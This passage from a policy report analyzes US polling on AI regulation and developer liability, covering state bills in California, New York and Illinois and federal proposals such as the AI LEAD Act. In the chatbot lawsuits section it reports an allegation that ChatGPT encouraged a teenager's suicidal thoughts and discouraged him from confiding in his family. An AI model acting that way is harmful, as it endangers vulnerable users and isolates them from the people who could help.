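Weighting probably explains the larger margin. When a few people count for much more than others, the result depends heavily on who those few happen to be. The design effect measures this loss of precision. If the weights average 1, it is roughly 1 plus their variance. Suppose a pollster gives half of a sample of 1,000 people a weight of 0.5 and the other half a weight of 1.5. The variance is 0.25 and the design effect is 1.25, so the sample is as precise as an unweighted one of 800.

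Dividing AIPI's margin of 4.2 points by 3.09, the more exact figure for a random sample, and squaring the result gives a design effect of about 1.85. The effective sample size is therefore about 545 people (1,007 ÷ 1.85). The margin is smaller for one-sided results, at about 3 points for the 86 percent who wanted an "off switch", and larger for subgroups. For the roughly 339 Republicans, it would be about 7 points if the same design effect applied.

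The margin of error covers only chance variation in who takes part. Question wording can matter far more, as it did in the polls on SB 1047. The formula also assumes random selection, which opt-in panels don't use. Langer quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, as calling a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading". The association's code does allow pollsters to publish a measure of precision if they explain the model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. AIPI's margin of 4.2 points is therefore best read as a minimum. It also doesn't account for people who had no opinion until AIPI asked for one.

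### Answers from people without an opinion

A non-attitude is an answer given on the spot by someone who had no view before being asked. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed sides on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, although national opinion had barely moved. Converse concluded that a minority had stable views and the rest were answering more or less at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern, because a person with a real but moderate opinion might reasonably answer them either way.

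In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion.

Liability for AI is less obscure than an imaginary law. Someone who has never thought about chatbots may still believe that companies should pay when their products hurt people, and can apply that belief to a new case. Their answer is improvised but reflects a real value. "Open sourcing" a powerful model is harder to judge this way, because many people don't know what the term means. This may be why more voters were undecided about open sourcing than about liability in 2023.

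In June and July 2026, 76 percent of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 21 percent said they had not used it in the past month, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. But respondents were judging their own knowledge, and having heard about ChatGPT doesn't mean they know the difference between negligence and strict liability.

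People are less certain when asked about particular institutions than about general aims. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 1 percent were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too much or too little, but 33 percent were unsure whether federal or state government should take the lead. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found something similar in the RAND survey of 2,000 Americans mentioned earlier. There, 78 percent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI at 6 or higher out of 10, but the most common answer to who should manage and operate such systems was "none of the above".

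Annenberg also interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, which allows a check like Converse's. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 on building data centers nearby. Random answers would give a correlation near 0, and identical answers would give 1. Some people probably did change their minds, since opposition to data centers rose by 12 points between the surveys. Answers about liability might be less stable, because liability comes up less often in everyday life than a nearby building project.

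Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and wanted to be sure that its questions measured "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions". One reason for doubt is that 48 percent of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with only 9 percent in a Monmouth University poll three months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and offered fewer answer options. Even on a nearly identical question about a federal agency for AI, support was 70 percent in one poll and 55 percent in the other. The samples also differed, so pseudo-opinions may not explain the whole gap, but firm opinions would be less likely to vary this much.

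Pollsters can reduce misunderstandings by asking a few people to explain a question in their own words before using it. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 academic papers with surveys about AI and found that 38 did not report testing their materials first. Fifteen did not disclose their funding, and 14 described their samples as representative, often using the term inconsistently. The review did not cover pollsters such as Pew or Gallup. AIPI says it develops and reviews its questions internally, but its staff know the subject well and might not notice that a respondent takes "liable" to mean "at fault".

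### The sponsors and their questions

AIPI describes its polling as independent research to inform policymakers, the media and the public. But AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, calls AIPI "a pro-caution advocacy organization". Demand Progress used its poll to oppose a liability shield, and the California Chamber of Commerce used its poll to oppose SB 1047. TechNet, a technology trade association, shares the Chamber's interest in lighter rules.

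These aims seem to affect which questions sponsors ask, and how they ask them, more than how people answer a given question. In 2023 AIPI paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording and target population, and says the results "tracked closely". This is useful evidence that AIPI's panels don't give unusual answers, but YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the two could share errors.

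A sponsor can get a helpful result from a fair question by choosing what to ask about. In June 2026, AIPI asked how much power states should have over AI, and only 16 percent of respondents wanted to bar them from regulating it. Annenberg had asked in the spring who should take the lead, and 52 percent said the federal government while 15 percent said the states. A supporter of state laws would quote the AIPI result, and an opponent would quote Annenberg's. Both results can be accurate, because half of AIPI's respondents wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passed a law.

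Sponsors also decide which questions to leave out. None of the liability polls described above asked whether people would accept making a chatbot's developer liable if the chatbot then refused medical questions. Sponsors can also withhold unwelcome results, and outsiders usually have no way to find out.

### How academic polls compare

Annenberg's surveys are a good check on the sponsored polls because they use probability samples and ask a short question without arguments. In February and March 2026, 65 percent of 1,330 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 68 percent of 1,320 adults said so, 22 percent said it had done about the right amount and 8 percent said too much. The three-point increase could be due to chance. In the summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans chose "too little", a much wider gap than on most of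 AIPI's questions about safety rules. People in both parties may accept a specific safety test even if Republicans are more wary of "regulation".

AIPI's results on safety testing aren't noticeably higher than those of nonpartisan researchers. In June 2026, 71 percent of its respondents supported mandatory testing of powerful systems before release and 13 percent opposed it. In February, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found 78 percent in favor of a government test for new AI programs that make important decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and 22 percent against. Almost no one was undecided on the Maryland question, and excluding undecided respondents from AIPI's result raises support to about 85 percent. The two results are fairly close, considering that the polls asked about different kinds of AI.

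AIPI's respondents do seem more pessimistic than Annenberg's on a more general question. In June, 56 percent of them were more concerned than excited about AI and 18 percent were more excited. In Annenberg's poll, 39 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country and 18 percent expected a positive one. However, AIPI asked about concern over "the risks", and a person can worry about risks while expecting the good and bad effects to balance.

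Academic and nonpartisan polls therefore support the broad finding that most Americans want more regulation of AI. They are much less useful on liability and open release, because they seldom include questions about either. Annenberg, for example, asked about neither in 2026.

### Surveys that brief respondents first

One way to deal with non-attitudes is to give people information before asking for their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation does this in surveys that take about 20 minutes. Respondents read a briefing on AI and a proposal, rate arguments for and against the proposal, and then say whether they favor it. Experts on each side review the text, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

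In the 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, 79 percent favored requiring AI programs that make important decisions to pass a test before use. Between 77 and 84 percent found each supporting argument at least somewhat convincing, and 59 to 69 percent said the same of each opposing argument, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. On a separate 0-to-10 scale, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70 percent rated the proposal above 5, so some of those in favor supported it only weakly.

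In 2026 the program asked 2,509 adults about similar proposals, describing each in a few sentences and giving no briefing. The table compares their answers with those from the briefed surveys of 2025 and 2024. The 2024 figures come from 3,610 registered voters in the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Proposal | Briefed, 2024 | Briefed, 2025 | Not briefed, 2026 |
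|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI programs before they make important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Let the government audit programs already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Require labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Create a federal agency for AI | 74% | Not reported | 80% |
| Seek a treaty against weapons that fire without human control | 81% | 74% | 79% |

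The briefings seem to have made little difference. This suggests that the quick answers weren't just guesses, at least on these proposals, although the samples and wording changed between years. All three surveys used opt-in panels, so careless respondents who clicked through without reading the briefings could also have made the results more alike.

The result may not apply to other AI policies. The Program for Public Consultation chose its 2026 questions because the proposals in them had already won support from both parties in surveys that briefed respondents first (*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 2026). Support for a less familiar proposal, such as a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, might rise or fall much more once people read about it, as SB 1047 lost some of its lead when respondents read further arguments.

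The briefed surveys did not ask whether developers should be liable, but one tested an argument about liability. Respondents in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) read that testing was unnecessary because, under existing laws, a company that made or used a harmful AI program "will be held legally liable". Sixty-two percent found this convincing. Since 79 percent favored testing, at least 41 percent must have found the argument convincing and still favored testing. Many people apparently see lawsuits and safety rules as compatible. The argument assumes that injured people can sue, but a liability shield would block some of those lawsuits.

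## State legislation: California's veto and Illinois's proposed liability shield

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on the safety of frontier models. None of these laws changes victims' rights to sue developers. Legislators had also considered bills that would have changed developers' liability. California's SB 1047 would have let the state seek large penalties and damages after a catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An Illinois bill would have shielded developers from lawsuits over catastrophes, but it never came to a vote.

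### SB 1047 from passage to veto

SB 1047 passed the California legislature easily. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, 2024, while the first poll on the bill was still under way, so senators could not have known its results. The American Prospect reported that the initial count in the Assembly in late August was 41 to 9.

Both sides used polls to try to influence the bill's outcome. In early August, AIPI cited its results as evidence that Californians disagreed with changes Anthropic wanted. Legislators amended the bill anyway, in ways that met many of Anthropic's concerns, and the company then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted its own poll just before the final votes. Politico's California newsletter reported the result before the Chamber had published the full poll, so readers could not easily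 check how the pollster had described the bill. After the bill passed, Economic Security Project Action publicized the finding that 80 percent of voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign it.

These efforts show that campaigners thought polls would help them. There is no direct evidence that a poll changed any legislator's vote, and the margins were too wide for a few votes to change the result.

Opponents focused on persuading Governor Newsom to veto the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to do so on August 15, and Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill the next day. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator both hired lobbyists with connections to Newsom. The American Prospect calculated that the first three signers of the congressional letter had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies,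 AI investors, software companies and their employees. But all three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many voters work in technology, so they had reason to oppose the bill even without the donations.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting and applied strict standards even to the basic functions of large systems. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that bad actors should face severe consequences.

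In its poll, the Chamber told respondents that SB 1047 would burden small startups, whereas Newsom's main objection was that the bill left smaller models out. His veto message did not mention public opinion, and he did not reject the principle that developers should pay for harm.

The veto went against the majority in every published poll except the Chamber's. Newsom may have vetoed the bill for the reasons he stated, because lobbying persuaded him, or both. He may also have doubted that many voters cared about the bill. The lobbying is well documented, but that doesn't show it decided the outcome.

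### What California and New York enacted

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Between the veto and the signing, a working group of experts that Newsom had set up published its recommendations. A press release from Wiener's office quotes Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who credited Wiener and the working group for the bill and called it "a triumph for transparency and trust".

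Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon.

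SB 53 omits SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care. It lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for each violation, whether or not the violation causes harm. Suppose a developer publishes a weak framework and follows it, and its model then helps someone make a weapon that kills 60 people. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that the developer had not taken reasonable care, and could have sought damages and a penalty equal to a share of the model's training cost. The developer may not have violated SB 53, though the victims' families could still sue it for negligence under existing law.

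The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced much of the text with rules close to California's. The final law lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and only the Attorney General can seek them. It expressly creates no new right for victims to sue, and it leaves their existing rights unchanged.

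This record only partly matches public opinion. Large majorities in most polls wanted safety rules, and both states adopted some. But in July 2024, 70 percent of Californians also supported holding developers liable for catastrophic harm, and California left that out of the law it finally passed. In New York, the evidence of pressure from companies is better than the evidence of pressure from voters. The news site Transformer reported that an early version of the RAISE Act required outside audits, and that legislators removed the requirement because of industry opposition.

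### The shield in Illinois's SB 3444

Democratic State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill's full text, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly), defines these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of computing power.

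To qualify for the shield, a developer had to meet three conditions:

- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol, and had followed it before releasing the model.
- It had published a report on its risk assessments when it released the model.

Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A developer that carelessly failed to notice the risk would be negligent but not reckless, so SB 3444 would have shielded it from liability when the harm was greatest. Suppose a developer's staff misread the results of a safety test, and someone uses the model to make a pathogen that seriously injures 90 people. The victims could sue the developer for negligence. If the pathogen seriously injured 120 people, the shield would apply and none of them could recover damages from the developer.

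Many other harms fell outside the shield. The woman who followed a health chatbot's wrong diagnosis would have kept her claim against the developer. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack would also have kept its claim if a human hacker had directed the model throughout, because the bill covered crimes only when the model acted without meaningful human intervention.

The bill would also have affected open release, since developers that publish weights risk being sued over misuse by strangers. SB 3444 would have removed much of that risk for the worst weapons attacks, because its shield covered harm that a model "materially enabled" as well as harm it caused directly. Developers would still have had to describe how they managed the risks of distributing the model. No published poll asked Illinoisans about the bill's effect on open release.

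The bill would have required little of developers in return for the shield. The protocol had to include a high-level summary of the company's tests, its risk thresholds and its safeguards, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them, and the company could redact trade secrets. A company that had already prepared a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

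OpenAI had asked for something similar in California. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom proposing that the state accept compliance with federal or international safety frameworks in place of its own rules (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Under SB 3444, a developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also count as complying with the Illinois act. The largest developers already had to publish safety documents in California, so they might have gained protection in Illinois without doing anything new.

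### The arguments over the shield

OpenAI publicly argued for SB 3444 mostly on grounds of consistency. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told senators that a patchwork of state rules could cause friction without making AI much safer, and that state laws worked best when they prepared the way for federal ones. A spokesperson said the bill focused on serious risks while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

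These are reasons for Illinois to adopt the same publication rules as other states, but not to protect careless developers from lawsuits, which neither California nor New York had done. A defender of the shield could argue that a single catastrophe might bankrupt a developer whose products benefit millions of people, or that the threat of unlimited claims would keep useful models off the market. OpenAI made neither argument in its reported statements.

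Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." That overstates the protection, because the bill left developers liable for reckless conduct and for smaller harms.

The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are usually liable whatever their state of mind. Under SB 3444, by contrast, even a victim who could prove an AI developer's negligence would have lost. Gabriel Weil, who had worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give companies almost total protection from claims over extreme events in exchange for very little.

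The strongest precedent for limiting liability in a catastrophe is probably nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear companies contribute to insurance pools that pay victims once a plant's primary insurance runs out. The pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. SB 3444 had no such fund, so victims of a merely careless developer might have received nothing. Weil also pointed out that experts broadly agree on how to prevent nuclear accidents, which is not yet true of AI. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, proposed making AI companies carry insurance to give insurers a reason to estimate the risks.

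### The claim that 90 percent opposed an exemption

In April 2026, Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, told WIRED that the group had asked Illinoisans whether AI companies should be exempt from liability and that "90 percent of people oppose it". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a column on the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax, reprinted the remark. The Secure AI Project is an advocacy group that supported stricter bills in Illinois, and it does not appear to have published the poll's question, sample or date.

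This makes the figure hard to use, because nobody outside the group can tell whether it describes voters or all adults, how many people answered, or what they had read beforehand. Wisor's paraphrase also suggests that the question was about a general exemption, whereas SB 3444 offered a conditional one for catastrophes. A person could reject a general exemption but accept the one in SB 3444. The reverse is also possible, since some people might be more willing to excuse a company for a chatbot's small mistakes than for a biological attack.

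The figure is higher than in any of the published liability polls described above, but it isn't implausible. In AIPI's September 2023 poll, 73 percent thought AI companies should be liable and 11 percent disagreed, so 87 percent of those who took a side favored liability. The same calculation gives about 76 percent for Demand Progress' poll, which directly compared liability with protection. A short question about exempting companies, without a "not sure" option, might therefore produce close to 90 percent opposition. If the group did offer "not sure", opposition in Illinois would be unusually strong. Readers can't tell which is the case without seeing the question.

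The claim also changed as other publications repeated it. PPC Land's summary of the dispute lists a majority of polled Illinois residents among the bill's critics, but Wisor had not said that respondents were asked about SB 3444, and most of them had probably never heard of it.

Legislators heard about polling at a Senate hearing on April 9, when Wisor told them that most Illinoisans supported regulating AI, especially to protect minors, according to Cutinello. Her article does not mention the 90 percent figure.

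### How the Illinois bills ended

Cunningham was already backing away from the shield by mid-April. He told Politico that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, and that Illinois had a long history of holding corporations responsible for negligence. He may have expected from the start to bargain the shield away, as sponsors sometimes do with the most generous parts of a first draft.

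In May, in testimony that Miller reprinted in a later column, OpenAI's Niedermeyer wrote to the Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state and national rules, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the shield for an endorsement.

In its reported arguments in April, OpenAI had avoided the subject of liability. But without the liability shield, SB 3444 would have had almost no legal effect. Publishing safety documents was only a condition for getting the protection, so a developer that published none would have faced no penalty.

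The main rival to SB 3444 was SB 3261, which Anthropic supported and State Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed a day earlier. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year, and barred them from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Large chatbot providers would have needed a plan for protecting children. Munis reported that the bill would hold developers liable when a chatbot harmed a child, but the bill's text provides only for penalties sought by the Attorney General, of up to $1 million per violation for frontier developers and $50,000 for chatbot providers. The bill was still in committee in late May.

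Senators instead put a compromise into SB 315, a placeholder bill from 2025. Transformer described it as a new version of SB 3261, though its title and the state agency that receives its reports match another of Edly-Allen's bills, SB 3312. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Cunningham joined as a co-sponsor. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The day after the Senate's vote, Cunningham's own bill, SB 3444, went back to the Assignments Committee, where bills often stay for good. The Illinois General Assembly's official history of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows no vote on it.

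Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. The law takes effect in January 2027, but it does not require companies to have a safety framework or an audit until 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the law closely follows those of California and New York. Its main addition is an annual audit requirement, the first in the country. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports the objection of TechNet, the industry association, that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without any national standard.

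The auditors will check only whether a company has followed the law and its own framework. Wisor, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. SB 3261 would have banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk, which might have covered such a case, but SB 315 left out that ban. The new law does not forbid open release, but publishing a model's weights counts as releasing it, so a developer must publish a transparency report first.

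The bills treated liability in very different ways:

| Bill | Outcome | Largest penalty the state could seek | Victims' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | 10% of the cost of training computing power, then 30%, plus damages | No new right, existing rights kept |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | $1 million per violation | No new right, existing rights kept |
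| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed, December 2025 | $1 million, then $3 million | No new right, existing rights kept |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Returned to committee, May 2026 | None for failing to publish safety documents | Barred for critical harms unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Still in committee in late May 2026 | $1 million per violation | No new right |
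| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | $1 million, then $3 million | No new right, existing rights kept |

The penalties in the three new laws are small for the companies they cover. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company covered by SB 315, and 0.1 percent of the property damage that the law treats as catastrophic. An ordinary negligence suit would likely be a much greater financial threat to a developer that causes a disaster, which is why the shield would have been so valuable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the final text of SB 315, preserves those suits by stating that it does not limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law.

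Other Illinois bills came closer to what poll respondents favored. In the same April hearing, Senator Sue Rezin presented SB 3368, which aimed to make companies liable when a chatbot's incorrect or dangerous information leads to physical or financial harm. In The Argument's poll, 79 percent of respondents favored nearly the same rule. Senator Rachel Ventura presented SB 2502, which would have defined AI as a product, and had also filed a bill on product liability suits against developers. An industry representative told senators that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment. SB 315 includes none of these proposals.

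If most Illinois residents did oppose exempting AI companies from liability, they got what they wanted when the shield failed. But Cunningham explained his retreat by citing the state's legal tradition, not a poll, and Niedermeyer described OpenAI's retreat as correcting a misunderstanding. Transformer reported that OpenAI's support for the bill had "prompted outrage", so public criticism may well have mattered. That outrage came at least partly from specialists such as Bullock, who called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. Anthropic's opposition and a rival bill that both companies could accept also made the shield easier to drop.

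The near-unanimous votes for SB 315 don't settle the question either. Safety groups, the two best-known developers and probably most voters all favored a law of this kind, so legislators didn't have to choose between them. SB 1047 is more revealing because it was popular but failed after serious opposition from industry.

### The Massachusetts poll

Two weeks after Pritzker signed SB 315, the MassINC Polling Group released an Anthropic-sponsored poll of Massachusetts voters. The Massachusetts Senate was about to debate similar rules as part of an economic development bill. The bill would require major developers to create safety frameworks and set up a commission to consider further steps, such as outside audits. Seventy-five percent of voters strongly or somewhat supported the proposed regulation, according to GBH, a Boston public broadcaster. At least 82 percent thought that AI could create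 serious risks, such as large cyberattacks, without regulation and safeguards.

Support for nine specific rules, including reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and paying up to $1 million for each violation, averaged only 56 percent. In California in 2024, by contrast, most of SB 1047's provisions were more popular than the bill as a whole. The difference may come from the question format, since people tend to select fewer items from a list than they would approve one at a time, but GBH does not describe how the pollster asked about the rules. The fine was the reported item most similar to liability, but it would punish a company for breaking safety rules rather than compensate anyone it had harmed.

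Anthropic had an interest in the poll's result because it was campaigning for state laws of this kind and had just supported the one in Illinois. The Senate was due to debate the bill on July 23. GBH's report came out before then, and no later account of what happened to the AI provisions turned up, so it is unclear whether legislators acted on the public's view.

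## National legislation on liability and on overriding state AI laws

Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed bills that would make AI developers easier to sue and bills that would override state AI laws. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither kind. Groups on both sides of the dispute over state laws commissioned and publicized polls. The sponsors of the main liability bill relied mostly on the stories of families who had sued.

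### The chatbot lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, took his own life. The court in this Florida case treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about its words. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product.

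*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, suggested that these two cases could soon clarify whether AI companies have a duty of care. But the parties in Garcia agreed to settle, so the Florida decision remains one trial judge's view.

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Durbin had previewed the bill that month at a Senate subcommittee hearing where three parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, saying parents can sue the manufacturer if the car injures their child, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The announcement cites no polls, although Demand Progress had asked voters about liability that same month.

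### How the AI LEAD Act would work

The bill would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute over whether they are. Its broad definition of an AI system covers software that uses algorithms to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The definition would probably include a bank's loan-scoring program as well as a chatbot.

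Under the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), an injured person could win against a developer by proving that any one of these failures probably caused the harm:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- The developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not match an express warranty, meaning a specific promise the developer had made about it.
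- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, including for people who misused it in a foreseeable way.

The rules on design and warnings are forms of negligence. The rule on defective systems is strict liability, because it would apply even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". It is still narrower than the rule that 79 percent of respondents endorsed in The Argument's poll, since it would not make a developer liable for a harmful answer unless the system was defective.

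If the woman with the wrong diagnosis sued over the health chatbot's design, she would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as one that sent users with certain symptoms to hospital, would have reduced the risk. If no reasonable design would have caught her illness, she would probably lose. The bill sets this requirement for claims of careless design but doesn't make clear whether it also applies to strict liability claims. If it does, strict liability would add little in cases about design.

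Other provisions would help injured people. If an incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, a court could infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong. Developers normally don't have to warn about obvious risks, but the bill would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. A system that broke a safety law would automatically count as defective for the risks that law addressed, but obeying the law would not protect the developer from being sued. Illinois's SB 3444, by contrast, would have protected a developer that followed its own safety plan.

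The bill would also cover more kinds of harm than negligence law usually does. The legislative tracker PRIA's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, lists financial injury, damage to reputation and mental distress alongside physical injury. A consumer defrauded by a chatbot might therefore have a claim that would fail under current law.

A deployer would be liable in the same way as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the health website from the woman's case as long as the developer was part of the case and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the website might have to pay instead, and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

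The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could all sue in federal court. They would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Developers could not use their terms of service to make users give up these rights. States could keep or pass stronger protections, so the bill would set a national minimum.

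The bill's effect on open release is harder to predict. Developers would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's "substantial modification", a term that, according to Barnes & Thornburg, covers only changes the developer has not authorized. Open-weight licenses usually allow modification, so the exemption might not protect companies that publish their models. It also doesn't cover negligence claims. Foreign developers would have to appoint a legal representative in the United States before making a system available there, and some of the Chinese companies that publish popular open models might not do so.

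### Objections and later liability proposals

Barnes & Thornburg is mainly concerned that the bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law. A developer could have to pay for design choices that were lawful at the time. Congress could fix this by changing the effective date. Deciding whether a defect existed "at the time of sale" would be harder, because developers keep updating chatbots after people start using them.

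The firm also reports complaints that the bill could stifle innovation and that its standards are too vague. The complaint about vagueness is partly justified while the industry has few settled safety practices, but developers already face the same uncertainty under negligence law. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors respond to the concern about innovation by noting that the bill prescribes no particular steps for developers. That flexibility is part of why the standards are vague.

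Free speech is another possible obstacle. The bill's findings state that it would not affect "expressive speech", but Reason notes that its definition of harm includes highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". A chatbot mostly affects behavior through words, so a court might have to decide whether a claim for that kind of harm punishes speech.

The bill has made little progress. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, signed on in March 2026, but PRIA lists no recorded votes. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

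Members of Congress have since suggested other liability rules. In early 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that would hold developers to a negligence standard and let individuals sue (Manatt, *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, 2026). Two proposals from the autumn concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of agents that harm them (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

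Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Republican Senator Josh Hawley's position as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version would have cut off states that regulated AI from $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

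The moratorium would still have allowed some lawsuits against developers, because it exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that don't single out AI (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The woman with the wrong diagnosis could have sued for negligence, but a state could not have enforced a new statute making chatbot developers strictly liable. Bullock writes that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws it overrode with "essentially nothing".

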